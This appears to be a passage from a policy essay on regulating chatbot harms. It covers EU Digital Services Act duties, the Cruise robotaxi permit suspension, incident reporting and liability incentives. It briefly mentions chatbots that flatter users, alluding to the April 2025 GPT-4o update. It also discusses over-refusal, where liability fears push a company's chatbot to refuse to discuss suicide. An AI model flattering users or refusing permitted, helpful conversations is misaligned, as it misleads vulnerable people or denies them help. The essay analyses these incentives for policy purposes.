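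On 31 August the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act, after OpenAI declared 159.1 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* calls it a "hybrid service" because it can answer by searching the web. OpenAI has until the end of December to comply with duties that include assessing and reducing the service's negative effects on users' physical and mental well-being. Of the rules discussed here, this is the clearest legal duty to consider gradual psychological harm. It has no threshold of 50 victims and doesn't require proof that a particular conversation caused a particular breakdown. OpenAI could still dispute whether a search engine's duties extend to personal conversations in which ChatGPT doesn't search the web.

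Two preliminary findings from late 2026 show how the Commission interprets the duty. In November it found that TikTok hadn't adequately assessed the "rabbit hole" effect, in which a feed keeps recommending similar videos about sadness, isolation or body image (Isola, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, 2026). A sequence of videos can be a risk even if each video is legal, and the same reasoning would apply to a chatbot whose replies are individually harmless. In December the Commission found that Meta had identified the risk of scam advertisements but that the risk remained largely unchanged through four annual reports (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Both companies can still contest the findings, but if the Commission confirms them, a company won't be able to satisfy the law by describing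 the same risk every year.

The weak point of the EU duty is that the company makes the first judgement about which changes need an assessment beforehand. The duty applies to functions likely to have a critical impact on the risks. An image editor for every account on X clearly qualifies. But OpenAI expected its April 2025 update to GPT-4o to be fairly subtle, so it would probably have concluded in good faith that the update didn't need an assessment. Regulators could fix this by tying the duty to the type of change, such as any retraining of the default model, rather than to the company's forecast of the effect.

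The EU has stopped relying on assessments for one harm and banned AI "nudification" tools, which make naked pictures of real people. The ban took effect in the first week of December 2026 and works like the vetoes described earlier. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed a new rule when it could have enforced its existing ones. Her doubt is reasonable, but a ban should be easier to enforce because a regulator has to show only that a tool does what the ban forbids, not that the company's risk analysis was inadequate.

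### What driverless taxis can and can't teach

Regulators of driverless taxis have been able to suspend a company's permits, a power that none of these chatbot rules provides. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a taxi from Cruise, General Motors' driverless-car company. The taxi hit her, stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. On 24 October California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver. It said the cars weren't safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information, because officials hadn't at first seen the part of the video that showed the dragging. Cruise replied that it had played them the whole video. Lawyers working for Cruise later found that staff had tried to play it all over a poor connection and hadn't described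 the dragging aloud.

The department took 22 days to suspend Cruise's permit. By its October update, Ofcom had spent nine months on Grok without reaching a provisional finding. This difference is mostly due to how the laws are designed. Cruise needed a permit to operate, so the department could suspend it first and leave Cruise to show afterwards that its cars were safe. Chatbot companies need no permit under the rules in the table, and a regulator generally has to prove a breach before it can stop them. Ofcom can ask a court to order internet providers to block a site, but it calls this a significant step with a high legal bar.

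Losing the permit also cost Cruise far more than its fines did. The company paid $1.5 million to the federal road-safety regulator for incomplete crash reports and $500,000 in a criminal case over a false report. General Motors, which had put billions of dollars into Cruise, stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024.

Cruise recalled 950 cars after the accident. In December 2025 Waymo, the Google sister company that now leads the American market, recalled 3,067 to correct how they behaved around school buses. Crash reporting has continued as the fleets have grown. Under a federal order amended in 2025, companies must report a driverless crash within five days if it kills someone, sends someone to hospital or involves a pedestrian, even if their software was not at fault. Since July 2026 California police have also been able to send the company a notice when a driverless car breaks a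 traffic rule, which gives officials a record of smaller failures before anyone gets hurt.

Regulators can divide a self-driving car company's crashes by the miles its cars drove, but chatbot incident reports come with no such measure of use. Waymo reported 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025, with about 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have had on the same roads. That is the company's own analysis, but outsiders can compare it with the crash reports. The mileage is still too low for a reliable comparison of deaths, because American drivers kill roughly 1.2 people per 100 million miles, so average drivers would have caused only about 1.5 deaths over that distance. Car regulators therefore also have to learn about the rarest harms from more common ones.

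Chatbot regulators could copy several parts of this. They could require incident reports regardless of fault, have each report name the model version, and ask for the number of users or conversations alongside the number of incidents. They could also punish a misleading report more severely than the incident itself. Requiring a permit for a company's default chatbot would be a much bigger step. It would let a regulator halt a release within days, but if officials had to approve every change in a model's manner, they might also delay fixes.

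Regulators still face the measurement problem. A crash has a time and a place, usually leaves damage, and often has an independent witness. Gradual harm in a private conversation may have none of these. Miles also measure exposure more consistently than conversations do, since a conversation can be a request for a recipe or three weeks of talk about secret mathematics. Suspending a chatbot can also be harder on users. Passengers can call another taxi if a service is suspended, but some GPT-4o users grieved when they lost the model. A regulator would therefore often do better to order a return to an earlier version than to suspend a chatbot overnight.

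### Whether the rules backfire

One objection to mandatory reporting is that it penalizes companies that look for incidents. California's 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that never searches its conversations has little to report, while a more diligent rival files dozens of reports and gets press coverage for them. Lawsuits add to the problem, because a written warning may later become strong evidence against the company. Meta's managers could reasonably conclude from the New Mexico case that their staff should have raised concerns by phone instead of in writing.

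Companies sometimes keep looking despite this. American law requires online services to report child abuse material they know about but doesn't require them to search for it, and many search anyway. But child abuse material is a special case, because people rarely dispute that it is illegal and no company wants it on its servers. A company has much less reason to look for users who have become too attached to its product.

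Regulators could answer most of this objection by requiring every large chatbot company to have clinicians check a random sample of conversations each quarter, using common definitions, and to report the rate for each model version. A company that searched harder would then get a more precise figure rather than a worse one. OpenAI's October 2025 estimates show that this is feasible. Whistleblower protection also makes it riskier for companies to deliberately avoid looking. California's law protects employees who assess the risk of critical safety incidents, according to CalMatters (2025), but it is of limited help to someone concerned about models that flatter users.

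The other objection is that liability makes companies too cautious. Suppose, to use invented numbers, a chatbot has a million conversations with people who mention suicidal thoughts. One ends in a death for which the company must pay $10 million, and two end with somebody deciding to live who otherwise wouldn't have. Nobody pays the company for those two lives. If each conversation earns it five cents, it takes in $50,000 and pays out $10 million, so it has a strong financial reason to refuse to discuss suicide at all, even though the conversations save more people than they harm.

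Too little liability also distorts a company's decision. A company that faces none would keep all million conversations even if they caused two deaths for every one they prevented. Courts can avoid encouraging either too much caution or too little by asking whether the company took reasonable care. A company that tested its model and acted on warnings then wouldn't pay damages for every tragedy among its users. This standard is hard to apply because jurors see the person who died but not the two people whose deaths were prevented. Counting unnecessary refusals as failures too would help correct for that.

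Fines for missing an incident report currently seem too small to cause much over-restriction. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.01% of that revenue, while the maximum fine under the Digital Services Act would be $600 million. The European Commission has fined some companies far less than that, including X, which it fined €120 million in December 2025 over its advertising records and other breaches. Private lawsuits probably matter more to OpenAI, which counts lawsuits over users' deaths among its top business risks.

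Rules can also remove a company's fear of losing users to a less careful rival, if they bind the rival too. The New Mexico judge let Meta keep infinite scroll because its competitors would have kept theirs. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the state laws apply to any developer whose frontier models people in California, New York or Illinois can use, wherever the company is based. If a duty to test for psychological harm applied as widely, it would delay updates to every large chatbot, so no company would lose users to a rival by waiting for the results.
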